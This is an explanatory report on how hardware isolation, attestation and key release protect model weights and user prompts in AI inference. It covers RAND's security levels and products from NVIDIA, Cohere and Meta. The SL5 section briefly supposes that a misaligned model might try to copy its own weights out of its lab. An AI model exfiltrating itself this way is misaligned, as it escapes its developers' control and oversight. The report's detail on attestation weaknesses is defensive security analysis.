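# Whose secrets hardware isolation protects in AI deployments: model owners, data owners and infrastructure operators

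## The three parties, the two secrets and what the hardware does

Running a trained AI model on new input, called inference, often involves several organisations. One trained the model, another supplies the text, and a third may own the computers. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that lets them share a computation without showing each other everything that goes into it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Encryption has long protected data on a disk and data crossing a network, but a running program normally keeps the data it is using in memory in readable form, open to the operating system and to anyone who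 administers the machine.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its architecture and weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The data owner supplies the prompts and files and receives the outputs. The paper calls the third party the service provider, a label that covers two separate jobs. The infrastructure operator runs the machines, and the service operator runs the inference service on them. A cloud company that only rents out virtual machines does the first job, while one that sells inference as a service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI, does both.

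That leaves two secrets to protect, the model owner's weights and the data owner's prompts and outputs. The infrastructure operator has no comparable secret, but it wants to be able to assure the other two parties that it cannot read theirs. NVIDIA's post *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also describes a risk to the operator, that a tenant's workload might contain malicious code and try to break out into the host.

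The running example is a hospital that sends patient notes to a lab's proprietary model and gets summaries back. The lab runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company. Stolen notes could expose patients even if the thief never publishes them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes how someone could train another model on stolen health records, and strangers could then query that model to reconstruct names, Social Security numbers and medical histories.

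During inference, the processor multiplies numbers that encode the prompt by numbers that make up the weights. It needs the actual values of both, so they cannot stay encrypted throughout, and the outputs are also produced as actual values. All of this therefore exists somewhere as plaintext, meaning readable, unencrypted form. On an ordinary server, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips includes the prompt, the generated tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the weights and the KV cache (stored intermediate results for the text so far).

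Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing directly on encrypted numbers, would remove the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet deliver the scale and speed that inference needs. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that the technique hides data but cannot by itself show that the operator performed the right computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared hardware isolation with such cryptographic methods, watermarks and other changes to the model, and found only hardware isolation viable. The practical aim is therefore to keep the plaintext where the wrong party cannot see it.

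### Five ways of combining the roles

The wrong party depends on who holds which role. The table shows who can read what without hardware isolation. "Can read" means that a party is technically able to, even if a contract forbids it. The hospital can always read its own notes.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who else can read prompts and outputs | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
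| Lab serves its model from a rented cloud | Cloud company | Lab and cloud company | Lab and cloud company |
| Cloud company sells the lab's model through its own API | Cloud company | Cloud company | Lab and cloud company |
| Proprietary model on the customer's premises | Hospital | Nobody | Lab and hospital |
| Third party hosts an open-weight model | The host, or a cloud it rents from | The host and any cloud beneath it | Everybody |
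| One company holds every role except data owner | That company | That company | That company |

The hospital example is in the top row. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post about early research, identifies two places where prompts are readable in such a service: the API server, which receives a request and turns it into tokens, and the inference server, which runs the model. The weights are readable only on the inference server. If both servers run on rented machines, whoever controls the cloud's hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) can in principle copy either secret.

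If the hospital buys the same model through the cloud company's own API, its encrypted connection now ends at the cloud company's service, which decrypts the notes and passes them to the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the data owner in this set-up as sharing its data with the service provider and not with the model owner. The lab can no longer see the prompts, and it has to place its weights on the cloud company's service.

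Running the model in the hospital's own server room keeps the notes inside the hospital, but it puts the model, the lab's most valuable file, on a customer's disks. NVIDIA presents this exposure as the reason frontier labs sell access through cloud APIs. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* also divides the customer into the enterprise data owner, which decides what goes into the model, and the platform operator, which runs the servers. A hospital may well not want its system administrators reading psychiatric notes.

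When a developer has published a model's weights, usually the only secret left to protect is the data users send to the model. The company hosting the model sees that data, but the developer doesn't. If an organisation fine-tunes the model on private data, its version of the weights is also worth protecting, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count that organisation as the model owner.

*SpliTEE* (2026) considers a single provider that owns the model, the service and the server. Hiding the weights from the user takes no special hardware in this case because the user receives only output tokens, although a user might be able to infer something about the model from enough outputs. The remaining problem is hiding the prompt from the provider.

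### Isolating memory, then extending the isolation to the GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the host's administrator and operating system from reading its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code that processes it. On servers, the TEE is usually an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, that runs on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology.

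*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it, so an administrator who dumps that memory from outside gets ciphertext. The trusted execution environment (TEE) also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging tools, because they would offer a way around the encryption. Software alone could not provide this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel driver that isolates a process but can be switched off by another kernel module.

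Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory. Code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory during computation, as Gu and colleagues explain, and the PCIe link between the GPU and the main processor is open to snooping. NVIDIA has offered protection against these risks since its Hopper generation. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU first establish a shared secret. The virtual machine then encrypts its data and places it in a staging buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into a region of its own memory that a firewall protects from the host.

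Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall on an H100 by reading the GPU's control registers as a hostile host might. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has not documented what these remaining fields do, and the researchers asked it to do so. They also found that some command metadata still crosses the link unencrypted.

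Their account, in which GPU memory holds plaintext behind access control, differs from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which describes the data and weights as staying encrypted in GPU memory as well. The two concern different chip generations. Still, the plaintext account fits better with the GPU's need to compute on unencrypted values, and it comes from people who examined the system as closely as a closed product allows.

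Those tests used a single GPU because the researchers' machine did not support more in this mode. NVIDIA states that its Blackwell servers extend the protection across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. In NVIDIA's benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, turning the protection on reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. NVIDIA was testing its own product, but if the figures are roughly right, speed is no longer much of a reason to leave the protection off.

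Not every accelerator has these features. As a fallback, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching an ordinary accelerator to the TEE on the main processor and restricting other access to the accelerator. They say this approach is not airtight, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Anthropic's own research design follows this general approach. A small trusted program, the loader, runs in a separate virtual machine, where it decrypts prompts and weights and drives the accelerator. Anthropic acknowledged that it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical datacentre. In the hospital's case, that would still require some trust in the cloud company.

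### Measurement, attestation and the release of a key

Isolation does little for someone who cannot tell what code is running inside. A dishonest operator could start a genuine TEE and load a program that forwards every patient note to a third party.

The remedy starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. For a confidential virtual machine, the measurements can cover the firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026).

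Attestation turns the measurements into evidence that a remote party, the verifier, can check. The verifier sends a random number as a challenge. The hardware combines this number with the measurements and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the result includes its random number and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Without the random number, an operator could replay evidence recorded while the machine was still in the expected state. GPUs produce their own evidence. The H100's report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. Intel recommends checking the GPU and the main processor together, because trust in the GPU's TEE depends on the main processor's TEE.

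The expected values come from an attestation policy, the list of measurements and settings that a party requires before it releases a key or sends data. Even a strict policy can approve bad software, because attestation only identifies the program. Someone must audit the program to find out whether it leaks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model provider and an application that logs what users send among the threats its design does not protect against.

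Two more components turn a successful check into access. A key management service, or KMS, stores encryption keys and decides who may use them. A key broker checks the attestation evidence against the policy and passes on a key if the evidence satisfies it. For the lab's weights on the rented cloud, the sequence runs like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, stores the encrypted file with the cloud company, places the decryption key in a KMS and gives the broker its policy.
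2. The cloud company starts the confidential virtual machine. Software inside it generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The virtual machine obtains signed evidence from the hardware. The evidence contains the measurements and also the new public key.
4. The broker checks the evidence against the policy. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key to that public key and sends it back.
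5. The virtual machine recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The public key is included in the signed evidence because all these messages cross the cloud company's network. If the public key travelled separately, the company could substitute its own, let the genuine TEE pass the check and then receive the key to the weights. The hardware's signature covers the public key, so substituting another would invalidate the evidence.

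Bartock and colleagues built a working version close to the hospital example, an encrypted model that makes inferences on sample health data in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their broker and their KMS each apply a policy, and the key is released only if both policies are met. (One of the three researchers works for Intel, which also supplied the broker and the attestation service, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together more than it tests them.) The exchange normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests. The scheme still depends on where the KMS is located, because anyone who can change its rules can release the key to themselves. It also depends on the chip's signing key being impossible to extract, even for someone with physical access to the chip.

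### One set of chips, two designs

Everything in that list protects the lab, and so far the hospital has gained little from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate a confidential-model aspect (weights and architecture) from a confidential-data aspect (inputs and outputs). A system can have either or both, and each needs its own design because the two secrets move through the system differently. The weights are one large file that enters the TEE at loading time and never has to come out. Patient notes arrive all day, the answers have to leave, and copies may remain in a cache or in a document store that the model searches.

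Whether the hospital's notes stay secret depends on where its encryption ends. If it ends at a gateway outside the TEE, as an ordinary secure web connection would, whoever runs the gateway can read the notes before forwarding them, even though the weights are safe inside the TEE. To prevent this, the hospital has to run its own version of the key exchange. Its software requests the evidence, checks it against the hospital's policy and encrypts the notes to the public key in the evidence, so that only the TEE can open them. Cohere, an AI company that sells its own models, describes a commercial service of this type in its *Confidential Computing Primer*. The keys are created inside the TEE, Cohere never receives them, and the customer's software won't connect if the evidence is wrong.

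In their draft, Bartock and colleagues blur this distinction by arguing that encrypting the model also protects the data it processes from indirect exposure. That may be true against someone who wants to steal the model and use it to infer things about the inputs, but it doesn't stop an operator from reading the notes as they are sent to the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require that the model owner be able to confirm which program handles its weights, but they list the equivalent check for the data owner as optional. They note that without this check, the data owner has to trust the model owner explicitly.

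The protection therefore depends largely on which parties the designers chose to distrust. The Confidential Computing Consortium specifies only that the outsiders "could include" administrators, service providers and the infrastructure owner. One deployment type that NVIDIA offers AI labs shuts out the infrastructure owner but still trusts the tenant's own administrators, who in the running example are the lab's staff. Cohere counts itself among the outsiders. *SpliTEE* assumes a provider that runs the agreed computation faithfully but looks at whatever passes through its GPU, which in that design lies outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have each party treat the other two as threats. If the lab tells the hospital only that its service runs in a TEE, the hospital does not know whether its notes are hidden from the cloud company, the lab, or both.

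## Protecting the weights from whoever runs the machines

For a lab, the weights are the secret, and whoever runs the machines is the adversary. Stealing the weights would spare a thief the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing either model would also require the training data and engineering know-how, whereas someone who copies the weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

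Once a model's weights are stolen, the lab cannot get control of that copy back. The lab can refuse requests or close accounts when people use the model through its own API, but it cannot stop a thief who runs a copy on other computers from using all of the model's capabilities without limits or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

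The better argument for protecting the weights ahead of patient data is that a stolen model with dangerous capabilities can harm people who never dealt with the lab or the hospital, and the theft of one file is enough. Permanence alone doesn't justify that priority, because leaked patient notes can't be recalled either. The argument about wider harm is much weaker for a model with modest capabilities. RAND sets aside models whose weights are not critical to secure, and sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download.

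Labs also have to put their weights on machines that belong to others. A lab that rents capacity controls a virtual machine but nothing underneath it, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out. Someone with physical access to the server could attach a snooping device to the PCIe link and rebuild the weights from the traffic without touching any software. Weights are also easy to target because common inference software such as PyTorch and vLLM keeps them in large unbroken blocks of memory throughout and reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* proposes scattering and shuffling those blocks in GPU memory to supplement hardware isolation.

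### RAND's conditions at SL4 and SL5

RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, meaning operations that top states can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which give only a few operations that priority. Confidential computing is first included at SL4, and SL5 includes everything required at the lower levels.

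Simply switching the feature on does not satisfy SL4. RAND sets three conditions for the TEE:

1. It protects against physical attacks. In 2024, according to RAND, the GPU versions did not.
2. The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and exists nowhere else.
3. The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response. It cannot output the weights or the key.

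The condition on keys is stricter than the others. It rules out the sequence in the previous section, where the lab keeps the decryption key in a KMS and sends it into the TEE after a successful check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this condition effectively requires running the KMS inside the TEE.

RAND recommends other measures alongside the TEE because it assumes that a state attacker will get through some of them. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and a physical cap on outgoing data, such as cables with limited bandwidth. If the cap were 5% of the weights' total size per year, the figure RAND uses as an illustration, copying all the weights would take 20 years. The machines need at least a room to themselves, and RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet SL4's requirements.

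At SL5, the lab can keep the weights on a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 GB a month. The alternative is a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key on request without revealing it. The weights would exist only inside the device's TEE, and the hardware would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5, including those on customers' premises, to use such devices. It knew of no existing device of this kind and judged SL5 unachievable in 2024.

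The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would already suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about the cap on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. But RAND reports "overwhelming agreement" that confidential computing is the next strategic step. This is a judgement about where to invest, since RAND also described the technology as not yet ready for production.

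### What has followed since 2024

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic developed the three conditions into a fuller design. Irregular says the paper goes beyond RAND's "brief directions". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report, so the agreement between the paper and the report is not independent confirmation.

The lab also wants to hide the model's architecture. All parties can normally read the program inside the TEE so that they can check it, but this means anyone could extract a secret from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want that program to be a generic loader that contains nothing specific to the model and receives the architecture encrypted, together with the weights. They also ask for defences against reverse-engineering the deployed model.

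The most direct successor is a draft standard from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years of time and up to $1 billion. They propose the Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed.

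Inside the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to stay secure even if an attacker controls the host computer. It would keep its keys in a secure element that the host cannot reach, and it would control which memory the host may read. Tamper protection would cover the compute cores and the memory where plaintext exists. They also make RAND's rule about approved code stricter, warning that a compromised host could string together small, individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. To prevent this, they suggest that the accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations, or the lab could combine the operations into larger units and verify that these do not leak the weights.

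Hardware on sale in 2026 does not fully protect weights from whoever runs the machines. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The technology still lacks protection against physical attack, though it has matured commercially since RAND called it nascent. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin generation as the company's third with confidential computing.

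The labs' own commitments have been more modest than SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy that Anthropic then had in force. It aimed to stop most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, against theft by states. (It rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

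The draft standard is written for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a lab can keep its weights locked in one guarded building, but a lab that wants to sell to the hospital may have to send its weights to customers.

### A proprietary model in the customer's server room

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture describes how to protect a model's weights from whoever runs the machines. One version runs the model in containers (packaged applications), each inside its own lightweight virtual machine. Another uses ordinary confidential virtual machines. In the container version, the lab that owns the model encrypts it and approves a set of measurements, while the hospital using the model provides the servers and starts the workload. The container image and model files unpack only inside the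 protected virtual machine, and a key broker releases the decryption keys after attestation, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*. The hospital's requests then reach the model through a gateway and network rules that the hospital has approved.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven roles, which it calls personas:

| Persona | Controls | Trusted for | Must not receive |
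|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, serving code, workload image, approved measurements, policy for the model keys | Defining the approved workload, protecting the model | Administration of the customer's infrastructure, its data stores, platform logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Data-handling and retention policy, approved users | Deciding which data may enter and which operational data to log | Plaintext weights, model keys, model internals |
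| Platform operator | Cluster, servers, firmware, network, storage, monitoring | Availability, approved operation, logs without sensitive content | Plaintext weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Container runtime, guest image, attestation components | Correct implementation, patches, enforcement of key release | Plaintext weights, customer data or platform administration, unless a contract allows it |
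| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, prompt handling | Authorisation and logging under the customer's policy | Model keys, plaintext weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verification and release policies, KMS settings | Enforcing the policies correctly, audit | Administration of the cluster or servers, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

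The hospital is the enterprise data owner, its IT department is the platform operator, its doctors are the end users, and it may well write the application too. The lab treats them all as one customer, and none of them is allowed to see the weights.

In the rented-cloud arrangement, the infrastructure operator could steal both the weights and the notes. Here the operator already owns the notes, so it threatens only the weights. The table reflects this by explicitly denying plaintext weights to four personas but customer data to only two, the model provider and the software provider, neither of which belongs to the hospital. The ban on decrypted memory also helps keep the notes from the hospital's own administrators, but that protection is internal to the hospital.

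The model provider also cannot log in to the running machine and read the data. The virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* places all personas outside the trust boundary of the environment where the model runs. But the provider supplies the program that processes the data, and NVIDIA's threat model does not cover malicious programs.

Two other exclusions have different consequences when the customer runs the machines. Hardware isolation does not stop the platform operator from switching off the server, blocking the network or deleting the workload. A cloud company that did this would harm its tenants, but a hospital running its own server would mostly harm itself. Hardware isolation also excludes physical attack, which puts the lab's weights at risk because the customer has the server in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack it.

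NVIDIA nevertheless promises "absolute IP protection from the host" (IP is intellectual property). That is hard to reconcile with its threat model, which excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). The design also falls short of RAND's conditions for SL4. It does not cover physical attack, and the decryption key exists outside the TEE, under the model provider's control, before the broker releases it. The code is prespecified and signed, but NVIDIA treats source review and third-party audits as extras that high-assurance deployments may require. The design would make theft much harder for an ordinary administrator or an intruder on the hospital's network, but not necessarily for a state with physical access to the hardware.

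### Keeping the weights from the lab's own staff

If a key never leaves the TEE, neither the cloud company nor the lab's own engineers can get it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a lab training a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An employee can steal the weights, and an intruder can take over an employee's account. Protecting the weights during inference achieves little if a plaintext copy remains on the training cluster.

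Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close this gap. The lab can tighten security on its training servers, encrypt the finished model for use in the TEE and then destroy the plaintext copy, but this leaves the weights exposed throughout training. Alternatively, the lab can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that no plaintext copy exists outside. They do not work out how to train a model this way.

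At SL5, RAND allows no backup route to the keys, so a lab that loses a key permanently loses the data. A lab might hesitate to accept that risk for a file that cost $100 million to produce.

Researchers would also lose some freedom. Some of RAND's experts said that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes giving staff narrow interfaces, since most work on a model does not require reading the full weights. Some work does, including certain kinds of interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its outputs. Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the Weight Enclave, along with training and fine-tuning, but leave open whether their checks on running code are feasible for such work.

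The draft counts the model itself as a possible insider. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might try to copy its own weights out of the lab. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at this, but many of its defences against states would also apply.

Enclaves cannot protect what engineers know. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival who learned them would still have to pay for the training run, so protecting the weights remains worthwhile.

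### What remains open for the prompts

Protecting the weights doesn't require protecting the hospital's notes. A service that decrypts the notes at a gateway outside the TEE still keeps the weights safe and could meet all three of RAND's conditions.

Protecting the weights can even be a reason to inspect more of the traffic. At SL4, RAND recommends a separate component, possibly another AI model, that examines outputs and blocks those that seem to result from malicious activity. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs and outputs among the assets to protect, but for the lab's sake, because attackers could use inputs to poison a model and outputs to imitate it. A lab could follow either document closely and still store every patient note in readable form.

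### Whether the customer gets a fair bargain

The hospital could reasonably object that it is paying to protect the vendor. It buys and powers the servers, yet it cannot inspect the program's memory while the program runs. The lab decides which software to approve and controls the keys, so it can presumably prevent the model from restarting. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), isolation can protect a provider's model on a customer's hardware, but when the provider hosts the model, the customer can neither enable a TEE nor verify its attestation unless the provider allows it.

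NVIDIA replies that the hospital would otherwise have to run an open model itself or share its data with a cloud-hosted one. With the sealed model in its own server room, the notes stay in an environment the hospital controls. NVIDIA adds that customers depend less on metered API access and can predict their costs better. The hospital also decides who may call the model and where its traffic may go, and it can enforce this on its own network without relying on the lab's honesty. But it has to leave some path open for attestation and key release, and a dishonest program might misuse it.

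NVIDIA sells the hardware for this arrangement, but its argument is sound if the hospital wants a proprietary model that the lab would not otherwise hand over. If an open-weight model would work equally well, the hospital could run it on the same servers and inspect all of it without needing a key from anyone. The lab can also argue that securing the weights protects people whom a stolen model might harm, which is a stronger justification than the vendor's profit. That argument applies to dangerous models, for which RAND would require protection that NVIDIA's design does not yet provide.

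## Protecting the prompts from the model provider and the cloud

The hospital wants to keep its notes secret, and the company that runs the model is the party best placed to read them. Mithril Security's *Trust model*, part of the documentation for a private-inference product called BlindLlama, ranks the parties by how close they are to the data. The AI provider comes first because its software applies the model to the user's text, followed by the cloud company and then the chip makers. The cloud company could also read the notes, but only by searching a virtual machine's memory, whereas the AI provider's software processes them routinely and may well log them.

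Even if the lab is honest, once the notes are on its servers in plaintext, its engineers and support staff can access them, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. After the campaign exposed leaks, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three providers. The customers might never have known otherwise, because reading a prompt leaves no trace on their side.

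Courts can also order companies to hand over plaintext. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from users who were not parties to the case. OpenAI fought the order and said it planned to add client-side encryption to ChatGPT. A lab that holds no readable copy cannot hand one over, although a court could still seek the notes from the hospital.

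Customers also fear that providers will train models on their data. Mithril Security points out that a provider could promise to use prompts only for inference and still train on them, and users would have no technical way to tell. There is little evidence that large providers do this. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, mentions a dispute in which OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, but that does not show that it did. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* traces a working Amazon cloud key, with about 18 copies elsewhere, to a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The key was there because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. Terms also differ between products. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing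 Private Inference*, OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data but does train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and these consumer terms cover a doctor who pastes notes into a personal account.

The hospital could sign a strict contract with the lab, as most businesses do. The contract would let it sue the lab for a breach, but it would not stop an intruder, and the hospital can't see whether the lab is complying. Terms also change, and Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. Under the current policy, Anthropic stores data from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

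### Checking the machine before sending the notes

Isolation only helps against the lab if the hospital's own software does the checking. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a research prototype on that principle. They distrust the cloud company and whoever runs the datacentre, and they trust the user's own computer, NVIDIA and AMD. Cohere sells a more developed version of the same exchange under the name Model Vault Encrypted. The customer runs a small Cohere program, a proxy, on its own network and points its applications at the proxy instead of at Cohere's service, as Cohere's *API usage* explains. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* sets out what happens next, which for the hospital would go like this:

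1. The confidential virtual machine starts and generates a key pair. The private key stays in protected memory, unlike the key to a lab's weights, which arrives from outside. The public key goes into the evidence that the hardware signs.
2. The hospital's proxy fetches the public key together with the evidence. On AMD machines it first sends a random number, which the evidence must contain. On Intel machines it receives a token from Intel Trust Authority, a service that has already checked the evidence, and the token expires within minutes.
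3. The proxy confirms that the evidence or token is genuine and recent, that the measurements match an approved policy, and that the public key is the one the evidence covers. The policy also requires that debugging is off and that the GPU is in confidential mode. If any check fails, the proxy refuses to connect and the notes never leave the hospital.
4. The proxy encrypts the notes to the public key and sends them. Cohere's load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, handles only ciphertext.
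5. Software inside the TEE decrypts the notes, runs the model and encrypts the summary before it leaves. The proxy decrypts the summary.

The AMD and Intel versions differ in who checks the evidence. With AMD, the proxy checks most of it on the hospital's premises and relies on NVIDIA's outside service only for the GPU. With Intel, the hospital accepts Intel's assessment of its own hardware. Intel will supply further proof that its verification service ran unmodified code, but that proof also comes from Intel chips, so it protects against a rogue operator of the service but not against a flaw in Intel's hardware.

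When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, a service described below, it found that the attestation reports could not be checked for freshness because they contained nothing to show when the hardware had produced them. An attacker who physically extracted a private key from one machine could have used it with that machine's old report to pose as a genuine TEE indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this.

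Cohere also displays a green shield beside each encrypted vault in its web application. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing ties the details on the screen to the connection that carries their data. The hospital's protection comes from the proxy's check and from a certificate attached to each answer, which the hospital's applications can verify.

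As in NVIDIA's benchmark, the slowdown is small, at least for larger models. Biderman and colleagues measured a fixed delay of 2 to 6 seconds for attestation at the start of each chat. The secure set-up then handled 22% fewer queries per second with a 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% fewer with a 32-billion-parameter one, averaged over batch sizes. The larger model spends more of its time computing and less moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. The overhead grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, which the researchers consider unusual for interactive chat.

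### Oblivious HTTP and the identity of the sender

Cohere's proxy uses Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a format the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024. It was originally designed to keep the contents of a request separate from the identity of the person making it. A request passes through two servers run by different organisations, a relay and a gateway. The user's device encrypts the request to the gateway's public key and sends it to the relay. The relay receives the device's network address but can't read the request. It forwards the request under its own address, so the gateway, which can decrypt the request, doesn't receive the device's address.

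A question about a rare illness reveals much less when nobody can link it to a person. Anonymity also makes a break-in less useful. An attacker who has compromised one server out of thousands and wants to read one politician's requests has to get them sent to that server. The routing system cannot direct them there if it has no information about who sent them. Apple calls this property non-targetability.

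The separation fails if the relay and the gateway compare records, which is why Apple hires outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, to run its relays. It can also fail without collusion if a malicious server gives each user a different public key, because the server can then recognise users by the key used to encrypt their request. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system was vulnerable to this attack, even though the OHTTP standard requires a defence. Apple defends against it by publishing its keys in a public log, where a key meant for only one user would stand out.

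This half of OHTTP helps the hospital less than it would help a person using a phone. The hospital's notes may contain patients' names, which a relay cannot remove. Each Cohere vault also serves a single customer, so Cohere knows which organisation sent a request regardless of the network address. Cohere's documentation describes the load balancer in the middle and mentions no independent relay. Cohere uses OHTTP mainly to carry ciphertext through its own equipment.

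In OHTTP, both ends derive the key for the answer from the encrypted request, so nobody in between can replace it. Venice, a company that resells private inference, used a different format that sent this key outside the encryption. Miller reports that Venice's own server rewrote that part of every request. An insider or intruder at Venice could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers, even though the prompts stayed encrypted on their way in. Another researcher found the flaw after four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed it.

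### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge to existing customers. Cohere is unusually explicit about whom the customer has to trust. The table condenses the lists in its *Security Model*.

| Party or component | Must the customer trust it? | Its part in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, including its operators and support staff | No | Runs the service |
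| Cloud company | No | Supplies the machines and can stop or restart them |
| Kubernetes (the software that places workloads on machines) | No | Schedules the work |
| Load balancer and network | No | Carry ciphertext |
| Component that creates the virtual machine | No | Starts it but cannot see inside |
| Intel or AMD processor and its firmware | Yes | Encrypts memory and signs evidence |
| NVIDIA GPU and its firmware | Yes | Runs the model |
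| Intel Trust Authority | Yes | Checks the evidence on Intel machines |
| Build process, container policy and container images | Yes | Determine which code handles the notes |
| Customer's own computers | Yes | Hold the notes and run the proxy |

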